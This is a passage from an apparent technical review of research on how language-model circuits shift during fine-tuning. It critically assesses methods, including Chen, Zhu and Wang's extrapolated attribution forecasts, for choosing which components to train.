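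Chosen components sometimes do better than random ones. The heads selected in *From Parameters to Data* clearly did, but the trial fine-tuning used to select them had already given some information about where training would make changes.

### Why knowledge tasks look more favourable

Researchers who edit facts in a model, or train it to lose some knowledge, often report much better results from targeting located components than random ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. They argue that factual knowledge depends heavily on MLPs and that MLP circuits move less, so the base model's circuit is still roughly right after training. They suggest that knowledge is harder to move because MLPs contain far more weights than attention does.

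The comparison covered two skills, continuing a repeated pattern and reversing a list, and two sets of factual questions. The skill circuits used 6% and 9% of the MLP components, while the factual circuits used 41% and 56%. The MLPs changed less on the factual tasks, with distances of 0.46 and 0.41 compared with 0.84 and 0.74 on the skills. Attention also changed less on the factual tasks, with distances of 1.15 and 1.20 compared with 1.65 and 1.54. Heavier use of MLPs therefore isn't the only reason the factual circuits are more stable.

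The next test made Mistral-7B unlearn either hazardous biological knowledge or the pattern-continuing skill. Forgetting is 1 minus the accuracy on the unlearned task, so higher values are better in both columns.

| Unlearned task and components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, all | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology, random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology, located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
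| Patterns, all | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Patterns, random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Patterns, located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Choosing located components instead of random ones improved forgetting by 2.0 points for biology and 0.3 for patterns. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from one task of each kind. Forgetting of the patterns was already above 95% with random components, which left little room for improvement.

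The training may have been unusually disruptive, and gentler fine-tuning might leave more of the original circuit in place. In a separate run that trained all components on the pattern task alone, accuracy fell from 0.45 to zero by the second epoch, stayed there until the fourth, and ended at 0.88. The circuit distance peaked at 1.65 in the third epoch and ended at 1.35, so some of the change reversed once the model had learned the task.

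### Circuits traced with gradient scores

Wang and colleagues did use gradients to follow circuits through fine-tuning. They chose mathematical tasks that the base model Pythia-1.4B did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, its accuracy was 18.3% before training and about 80% after it. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA and ran EAP-IG, the edge attribution method with integrated gradients, at the start and at ten later checkpoints, keeping 5% of the edges each time. Their measure of change is

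change rate = average number of edges that enter or leave between checkpoints / number of edges in the first circuit

with a matching rate for nodes, the heads and MLPs themselves. Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components, which lies somewhere between reuse and relocation. They found the same pattern with full fine-tuning, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

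Part of the difference follows from the definitions. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so if training replaces nine of a head's ten edges, the head still counts as unchanged. Edges near the cut-off can also enter or leave the circuit without any training, as they did when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts. But that noise should stay fairly constant during training, whereas the number of changes fell from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy improved, so at least some of the rewiring seems to come from learning.

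The base model's circuits reproduced at least 77% of its behaviour on the main tasks, but most of that behaviour consisted of wrong answers. A faithful circuit in a base model can therefore describe how the model gets a task wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning to build on such a circuit.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also used EAP-IG, to look for attention heads that join the circuit when a model learns to write out long chains of reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. Its circuit for competition maths problems had 56 heads. A version trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept about two-thirds of these and gained 32 others. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added 34.

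Reinforcement learning added fewer heads, 19 or 20 depending on the training problems. It used GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Heads joined and left the circuit throughout this training, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Heads added by supervised fine-tuning usually stayed in the circuit.

Park and colleagues contrast these new heads with the reuse that Prakash and colleagues found, and suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the type of training. However, their comparison of the original and trained models has a serious flaw, because the prompts changed too. For the original model, the clean prompt contained the opening of its own answer and the corrupted prompt contained the opening of a reasoning model's answer. For the trained models, the two were swapped. A head could therefore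 join the circuit because it was processing different text.

The ablation results are mixed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, removing some of the new heads lowered accuracy on the AMC maths competition from 66.2% to 59.0%. Removing heads that belonged only to the original model's circuit lowered it further, to 53.0%, so the trained model still relied on heads that were no longer in its identified circuit. The new heads mattered more on AIME 2025, a harder competition. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the new heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of only four problems on a 30-problem test.

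One result suggests that some of the "new" heads were already in use before fine-tuning. Removing about ten of the heads that had appeared during supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy on a general maths test from 56.0% to 0.1%. Since 56.0% is the original model's score, the heads appear to have been removed from that model, not the fine-tuned one. If so, they were already indispensable, and the first circuit search missed them.

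### Choosing components with hindsight

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a better prediction of the fine-tuned circuit would help. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic without restrictions, found the fine-tuned model's circuit, and used it to choose which components to train. Accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA was clearly better than when they used the base model's circuit. This method is impractical because it requires the fine-tuning run that the selection is supposed to guide. But the result suggests that the choice of components can matter when it is based on good enough information, which is surprising given how little the choice mattered in the test of circuit sizes.

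Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on more tasks. They compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning, picked the five layers whose edges had changed most, and trained again with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. As a control, they put the larger matrices in five random layers instead. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Task | Layers with the most circuit change | Random layers |
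|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiples | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The chosen layers usually had a higher learning rate than the rest of the model. It isn't clear whether the random layers did too, so the learning rate may explain some of the gain.

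In an experiment that came closer to a forecast, Wang and colleagues chose layers for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They used the circuits for addition and subtraction and for multiplication and division, not the combined task's own circuit. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% for layers chosen from the combined task's circuit. Circuits from related tasks provided much of the benefit, at least when the new task combines the old ones.

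Chen and colleagues think that gradients might provide such foresight from the base model alone. Their appendices compare several ways of choosing the components to train on arithmetic:

| Selection method | Circuit distance |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.27 |
| DEPN | 1.29 |
| WAGLE | 1.31 |
| ACDC | 1.42 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.55 |

The first three use gradients. DEPN adds up a neuron's gradient as its activation rises from zero, much like integrated gradients. WAGLE combines the gradients of two losses, one on what the model should forget and one on what it should keep. Chen and colleagues argue that because fine-tuning also follows gradients, gradient scores are better for identifying components that will matter later.

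The smaller distances are weak evidence for this. Edge attribution patching had an arithmetic accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for Edge Pruning. It did better on the "he" or "she" task, with 0.91 against 0.84, but its OpenBookQA accuracy was slightly lower. Random selections of various sizes had distances between 1.21 and 1.41 on arithmetic, so the gradient methods were no better than chance by this measure. A small distance also doesn't show that a method chose the right components, since training that changed nothing would have a distance of zero.

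### Change near the output

How much a layer changes can also be a poor guide to its importance. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examines four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, after full fine-tuning on sentiment, question answering or translation. The layers whose attention patterns had changed most were often not those with the highest edge attribution scores. High scores clustered in a few layers, while changes in attention were more evenly spread. Residual stream vectors changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

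The edge scores did identify important connections. Patching the 400 highest-scoring edges lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The scores also show that a trained model can depend on layers that training changed little, as in the earlier example where the model came to rely more on part a while a's weight hardly changed. But they come from the fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether scores from the base model would have identified the same layers.

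The same paper reports that fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on an unrelated one, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more high-scoring edges. Freezing the shared components during training prevented some of this harm. This supports also using attribution scores to choose which components to freeze, although the experiments on Mistral-7B suggest that freezing random components can help too.

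In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a study of 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Billa (2026) found that change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs. For each run, he recorded the model's internal vectors at seven depths before and after training, rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch. He counted change as increasing if a line through the seven measurements had a positive slope.

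This could simply mean that later layers receive larger updates because they are closer to the loss. To test that, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step so that

size of the update / size of the layer's weights = 0.001

The direction of each update stayed the same, but no layer could take larger relative steps than another. These are the slopes for models that continued to train on next-token prediction:

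| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Larger updates therefore explain the whole pattern in Pythia-160M, about two-fifths of it in CodeGen, and none of it in OPT or GPT-2. In OPT and GPT-2, each layer's MLP takes the output of its attention heads as input, while in Pythia and CodeGen the MLP and attention heads run in parallel on the same input. Billa first linked the results to this difference, but the link didn't hold in larger models, where the slope with equal steps was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B.

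The training objective also mattered. With SimCSE, which trains a model to give matching sentences similar vectors, equal steps removed or reversed the slope in all four models in the table. Billa thinks the early layers receive almost no useful gradient from this objective, so enlarging their updates mostly adds noise.

Mismatch could build up with depth even if all layers changed equally, because the vectors at a late layer contain the changes made by every layer before it. A slope that remains with equal steps therefore doesn't prove that the late layers have a special role.

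Billa also used gradients to predict the slope, or how sharply change rises towards the output, before training. He ran each base model on the same text with its pretraining objective and with a new one, then measured the difference between the two last-layer gradients. A larger difference tended to go with a steeper slope in eight of nine models. Each comparison covered only four or five objectives, and the method doesn't predict which heads or MLPs will perform the new task.

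## Forecasting which components a fine-tuned Mistral-7B will use

Choosing components for arithmetic worked better when the choice was based on the circuit of an already fine-tuned model. In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (August 2026), Chen, Zhu and Wang try to get similar information from a tiny trial run. They measure how each attribution score begins to change during the run and project that change forward. All three also worked on the study of circuit movement by Chen and colleagues, so the evidence for this solution is not independent of the evidence for the problem.

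### From present scores to forecasts

The method starts from attribution patching scores and works as follows:

1. Compute every component's score in the base model.
2. Fine-tune a copy for one epoch on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction of change.
3. Calculate how fast each score changes as the weights start to move in that direction.
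4. Move the weights K times as far as the trial moved them, in the same direction, and calculate the rates there.
5. Combine the score and the two rates into a forecast.
6. Repeat for ten random values of K and average the results.

The formula in step 5 is

forecast = present score + ½ · (starting rate + ending rate) · K

where the rates are per unit of distance, and one unit is the distance the trial moved.

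Suppose component A has a score of 0.2, which rises at a rate of 0.01 at the start and 0.03 at a distance of 20. Its forecast is 0.2 + ½ × (0.01 + 0.03) × 20 = 0.6. Component B's score stays at 0.5, so its forecast is 0.5. The forecast ranks A first, whereas static localization would rank B first. Using only the starting rate, A's forecast would be 0.4. The order also depends on K. If A's rate rises evenly, it is 0.02 at a distance of 10, so A's forecast there is 0.35, which is below B's.

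Training can change both factors of a score. If d is the difference in activation between the two prompts and g is the gradient of the metric, then

rate of the score = (rate of d) · g + d · (rate of g)

A component that responds identically to both prompts has d = 0 and a current score of zero, so static localization would miss it. It can still get a high forecast if training makes it respond differently. For example, if g = 1.5 and d grows at 0.02, its score rises at 0.03.

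The rate of g is a second derivative, so calculating it exactly takes a lot of compute. Chen, Zhu and Wang estimate it by comparing the gradients before and after the trial. Surprisingly, this estimate produced circuits closer to the fully tuned model's circuit than the exact second derivative did. The method's success may therefore not depend on how accurately it follows the formula.

Their comparison also leaves out a simpler method, which is to run ordinary attribution patching on the model with the extrapolated weights. Computing the ending rate already requires that model, and this method would give the exact score at that point, which the formula only approximates from the rates at the two ends.

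### Static, trial-step and forecast selection

Chen, Zhu and Wang used the forecasts to fine-tune Mistral-7B in two ways. In the component-level version, each weight matrix gets LoRA matrices whose size, called the rank, depends on that weight matrix's place in the ranking. The LoRA ranks run from 1 to 32 and average 8. The random control assigns the same set of ranks to the weight matrices at random.

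They compared the forecast with this control, full training, static scores from the base model, and scores computed on the model right after the trial. The table gives accuracy in percent. Logic means evaluating true-or-false expressions, and language covers five tasks, including judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases.

| Selection, component level | Logic | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
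| Full training | 99.73 | 96.33 | 71.83 |
| Random | 99.64 | 96.86 | 76.41 |
| Static | 99.75 | 96.33 | 83.52 |
| After the trial step | 99.96 | 96.21 | 99.60 |
| Forecast | 100.00 | 97.55 | 100.00 |

On logic and language, all five results lie within about 1.4 points, so the choice of components mattered little. The choice mattered a lot on arithmetic, but nearly all of the improvement over static selection came from the trial step. Extrapolating further added only 0.4 points because there was very little room left for improvement.

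The extrapolation could help more in the second version, which scores individual weights (the paper calls them neurons) and trains the top 20%, about 1.4 billion.

| Selection, individual weights | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 69.27 | 15.66 |
| Random | 88.31 | 43.77 |
| Static | 87.49 | 55.83 |
| After the trial step | 92.76 | 87.16 |
| Forecast | 98.51 | 98.79 |

Here the forecast beats the trial-step scores by 11.6 points on arithmetic and 5.8 on logic, the clearest numerical evidence that extrapolating helps.

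The full-training baseline looks faulty, though. The fully trained model got 15.66% of the arithmetic questions right, and guessing among the seven options would get about 14%. Every method used the same learning rate and three epochs. A different learning rate might have improved full training, and perhaps the weaker selections too, so the experiment may measure which selection learns fastest under those settings. It is also unclear why full training, which involves no selection, scores 71.83% in one table and 15.66% in the other. The higher figure may come from LoRA with equal ranks everywhere.

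Static selection beats random selection here by 7 points for components and 12 for individual weights, whereas Chen and colleagues found in the earlier study that located components did no better than random ones on arithmetic. The earlier experiment also trained the model to keep its old answers and froze everything outside the selection, while the component-level version here lets every component change a little. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so the failure of static selection on arithmetic is less settled than either paper suggests.

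The arithmetic questions are also easier than they sound. One asks for 80 plus 29, and its options include two nonsense strings and the number 54942. In a seven-digit example, the correct sum is the only option with eight digits. A model could answer many such questions by estimating the size of the result, so 100% accuracy doesn't mean it learned exact addition.

The paper gives two accuracies for the forecast on language: 97.55% in the comparison above and 87.55% in its main comparison with other methods. The figures for individual weights also differ by exactly ten points (96.31% and 86.31%), while the logic and arithmetic figures match. The paper also lists 97.55% for sentiment alone, so one table may cover five language tasks and the other only sentiment, but then two differences of exactly ten points would be a strange coincidence. If 87.55% is the right figure for the comparison above,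 the forecast did worse on language than full training or random selection.

### Harder sums and larger models

Chen, Zhu and Wang also varied the difficulty of the arithmetic, from two to seven digits and from one to six operations. As the problems got harder, accuracy fell steeply with static and trial-step selection but much less with the forecast. They attribute this to harder tasks requiring larger weight changes, which make scores from the base model or from just after the trial more outdated.

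This is the result one would hope for if the method really predicts the effects of later training. But the method mainly assumes that training continues in its initial direction, which is less likely to hold over a longer run. The forecast therefore seems to help most where straight-line extrapolation should be least reliable. Perhaps the initial direction remains informative even after training departs from it, because the method only has to rank the components, not predict their exact scores.

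The advantage also held in larger models. On problems with five and six operations, the forecast gave the best accuracy in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B. The time to compute the scores grew faster than model size, but the total time, including fine-tuning, was still among the lowest of the methods compared.

### Overlap with the fully tuned model

Chen, Zhu and Wang tested whether the forecast finds the components that unrestricted training would use. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B without restrictions on four tasks and listed the 50 components with the largest effects in each tuned model. The table gives the percentage of these components that were also in each method's top 50.

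| Task | Static | After the trial step | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated patterns | 22 | 18 | 28 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Name completion | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Python documentation | 24 | 22 | 28 |

The forecast did best on every task, and all three methods did far better than chance, which would be around 1% overlap with roughly 4,000 components. The forecast is useful, but it identified only 14 to 18 of the fully tuned model's top 50 components. The individual-weight version had a similar overlap, 30% to 34%.

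The trial-step scores are no better than static ones by this measure. Chen, Zhu and Wang conclude that the model after the trial is still very close to the base model. That makes it hard to explain why trial-step selection raised arithmetic accuracy from 83.52% to 99.60%. This may be partly because the overlap tests used different tasks, and the base model already did well on at least three of them. For arithmetic, the forecast's overlap was 31.4%, but there is no matching figure for the other two methods.

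If overlap and accuracy can diverge like this, training the selected components may work well for reasons other than their match with the future circuit. They might respond quickly to the first gradients, like the heads selected in *From Parameters to Data*.

Restricting the training can also make a correct forecast wrong. The trial run shows what training changes when every component is trainable, but the method then uses that result to limit what can change. When Chen and colleagues made Mistral-7B unlearn biological knowledge, freezing parts of the model moved the circuit further from where it started. The circuit distance for attention was 0.84 with all components trainable, 1.05 with only the located ones and 1.12 with random ones. This affects the component-level forecast less, because even the lowest-ranked component gets a small LoRA matrix.

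### How far ahead the forecast looks

The derivation describes fine-tuning as many equal steps in one direction. It uses an operator familiar from quantum mechanics to show that the rate after K steps equals the rate at the point K steps away. This is true of any smooth, straight path. The derivation gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning follows a straight path, and only experiments can show whether it does.

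The assumption may be less demanding than it seems, because the forecast doesn't extend very far into training. For each arithmetic subtask, the trial uses 100 training examples once. The main training uses all 10,000 three times, so it processes 300 times as many, at a learning rate 100 times higher. If the batch size is the same and the length of a step is proportional to the learning rate, the main training would move the model about 30,000 times as far as the trial if every step pointed the same way, and about 1,700 times as far if the steps pointed in random directions. The largest K in the range for arithmetic is 80, so on this rough calculation the forecast reaches less than 5% of the way to the finished model.

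The method therefore looks more like an amplified measure of training's initial direction than an estimate of its endpoint. Even for the highest-ranked components, the base model's own attribution score was at most a tenth of the term added by extrapolation, so the ranking is almost entirely a ranking of rates. A ranking by rates alone might do just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

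A smaller trial also gave better forecasts. On name completion, cutting the trial from 20% of the training data to 1% raised the average overlap with the fully tuned model, as did lowering the learning rate and the number of epochs. With only one or two examples, the forecasts became erratic and the average overlap fell. Chen, Zhu and Wang think a small first step leaves more freedom for the extrapolation. But so few examples may point in a direction specific to them.

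The useful range of K depends on the task. For arithmetic and logic, where the base model's accuracy was near zero, forecasts worked about equally well for K from 10 to 80. For tasks the model already did well, the best values lay between 0 and 10. Chen, Zhu and Wang found these ranges by comparing forecasts with fully tuned models, which the method is meant to do without. Someone with a new task could use the base model's accuracy to choose a range, if the same pattern holds there.

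They also trained a small network to predict K from the residual stream, again using overlap with the fully tuned model as the training target. When the network read from the middle or last layer, it did about as well as averaging ten random values. When it read from the first layer, it chose a K of 15.3 for logic and 24.8 for arithmetic, and the overlap dropped from around 31% to 24% and 26%. Accuracy after training was still 98.82% and 99.17%, so a poor K did little damage on these tasks. This is reassuring for anyone using the method, but it is another sign that overlap is only weakly related to accuracy.

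The rankings are fairly repeatable. Across runs with different random seeds, trial examples and values of K, the rank correlation among the top 50 components was at least 0.83. Accuracy hardly varied, but almost every run was close to 100%, which left little room for variation.

### A forecast against hindsight

CircuitLoRA, which Wang and colleagues used to choose layers with hindsight, was the strongest competing method in the main comparison. It reached 98.60% on arithmetic and 97.67% on logic. The component-level forecast reached 100% on both without using a fully tuned model.

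A forecast is unlikely to be better than the thing it forecasts. The difference more likely arises because CircuitLoRA enlarges the matrices in whole layers, while the forecast is used to set a rank for each component separately. A fairer test would order the same components by their scores in the fully tuned model and assign LoRA ranks in the same way. This would give a ceiling against which to judge the forecast, which the current comparison lacks.

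The other competing methods did much worse on arithmetic. The gradient-based WAGLE reached 66.39%, and the circuit-based CLUE reached 52.78%. But random selection with LoRA reached 76.41%, so much of the forecast's lead over these methods probably comes from LoRA. Chen, Zhu and Wang acknowledge that LoRA is well suited to narrow tasks with a fixed format.

Placement may also matter less with more trainable weights. When Wang and colleagues raised the rank from 32 to 64 in the chosen layers and from 8 to 32 elsewhere, the advantage of chosen layers over random ones on number sequences fell from 10.5 points to 2.5. The forecast's average rank of 8 is at the low end, where good placement helps most.

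### Predicting change without a trial run

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecast some internal changes with no training step. It predates the work of Chen, Zhu and Wang, who present theirs as pioneering the prediction of mechanisms before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero on any given input. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

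They put worked maths solutions in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recorded which features changed. They then fine-tuned the model on 817 such problems. Of the 100 features that shifted most during fine-tuning, 57 were also among the 100 that shifted most in response to the prompt. The overlap was much lower for the raw activations, so the method depends on having a good autoencoder.

This 57% isn't directly comparable with the 28% to 36% above, because Zhang and colleagues predicted which features in one layer would change, and a feature can change without becoming important to the answer. Their model was also already instruction-tuned. Still, solved examples in a prompt take far less compute than even a small fine-tuning run, and they might be another way to estimate the direction attribution scores will move.

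### Answers longer than one token

Chen, Zhu and Wang limited every answer to a single token, such as an option letter or "True". This gives attribution a clear metric, but most fine-tuning teaches models to write longer responses. The researchers acknowledge that extending the method to longer responses would require combining mechanisms from many forward passes.

*MechSparse* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) provides independent evidence on longer outputs, though only for scores taken before training. Ha Xuan et al. fine-tuned Ministral-8B Instruct to find names in Swahili text and return them in JSON. They ranked heads and MLPs by activation patching, with some extra credit for pairs that worked well together, and attached LoRA matrices to the highest-ranked ones. The table gives the average score over three training runs, from 0 to 1, for finding the right names with the right types.

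| Basis of selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Size of activations | 0.539 |
| Activation patching | 0.511 |
| Size of weights | 0.496 |
| Random | 0.433 |
| Fisher information from gradients | 0.338 |

Selecting components by static patching scores clearly beat random selection here, so the scores can contain useful information about where to train. Choosing the components with the largest activations did better still, and took 19 seconds to compute compared with about 1.7 hours for patching. Gradient-based selection did worse than random. With four times as many trainable weights, random selection scored 0.600 and patching 0.583 in a single run. On translation into Swahili, no difference between methods was statistically reliable.

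Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that large activations mark the components that produce the brackets, labels and other fixed parts of the format. Their prompt pairs changed only the names or types in the text, so patching gives low scores to components that both prompts use. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because patching was only slightly better at locating the names, 0.208 against 0.202, which is well within the variation between runs. But the explanation fits how paired prompts work, and it would also apply to the forecast. If a component has the same activation on both prompts before and after training, its forecast score stays at zero, however much the new format depends on it. Tests with one-letter answers would hardly reveal this weakness, because they involve very little formatting.

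Other signals from an untuned model have helped with longer answers. In *IFCLoRA*, Zhang, Liu and Cheng (2026) set LoRA ranks by zeroing each attention matrix's output and measuring how much the outputs of later matrices changed. They gave higher ranks to matrices on strong paths from input to output, with an adjustment based on gradient times activation. With these ranks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.53% on school maths problems with written-out solutions, compared with 67.78% for ordinary LoRA, and 48.98% on a programming test, compared with 42.89%.

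IFCLoRA also uses these measurements to set the starting values of the LoRA matrices, so the choice of ranks may account for only part of the gain. GoRA, which uses gradients to set both the ranks and the starting values, came close on the same tests, with 72.23% and 48.37%. Neither method forecasts how scores will change. Comparing rank allocation based on the forecast with IFCLoRA and GoRA, using the same total rank and tasks with long answers, would show whether forecasting adds anything to a good measurement of the untuned model.
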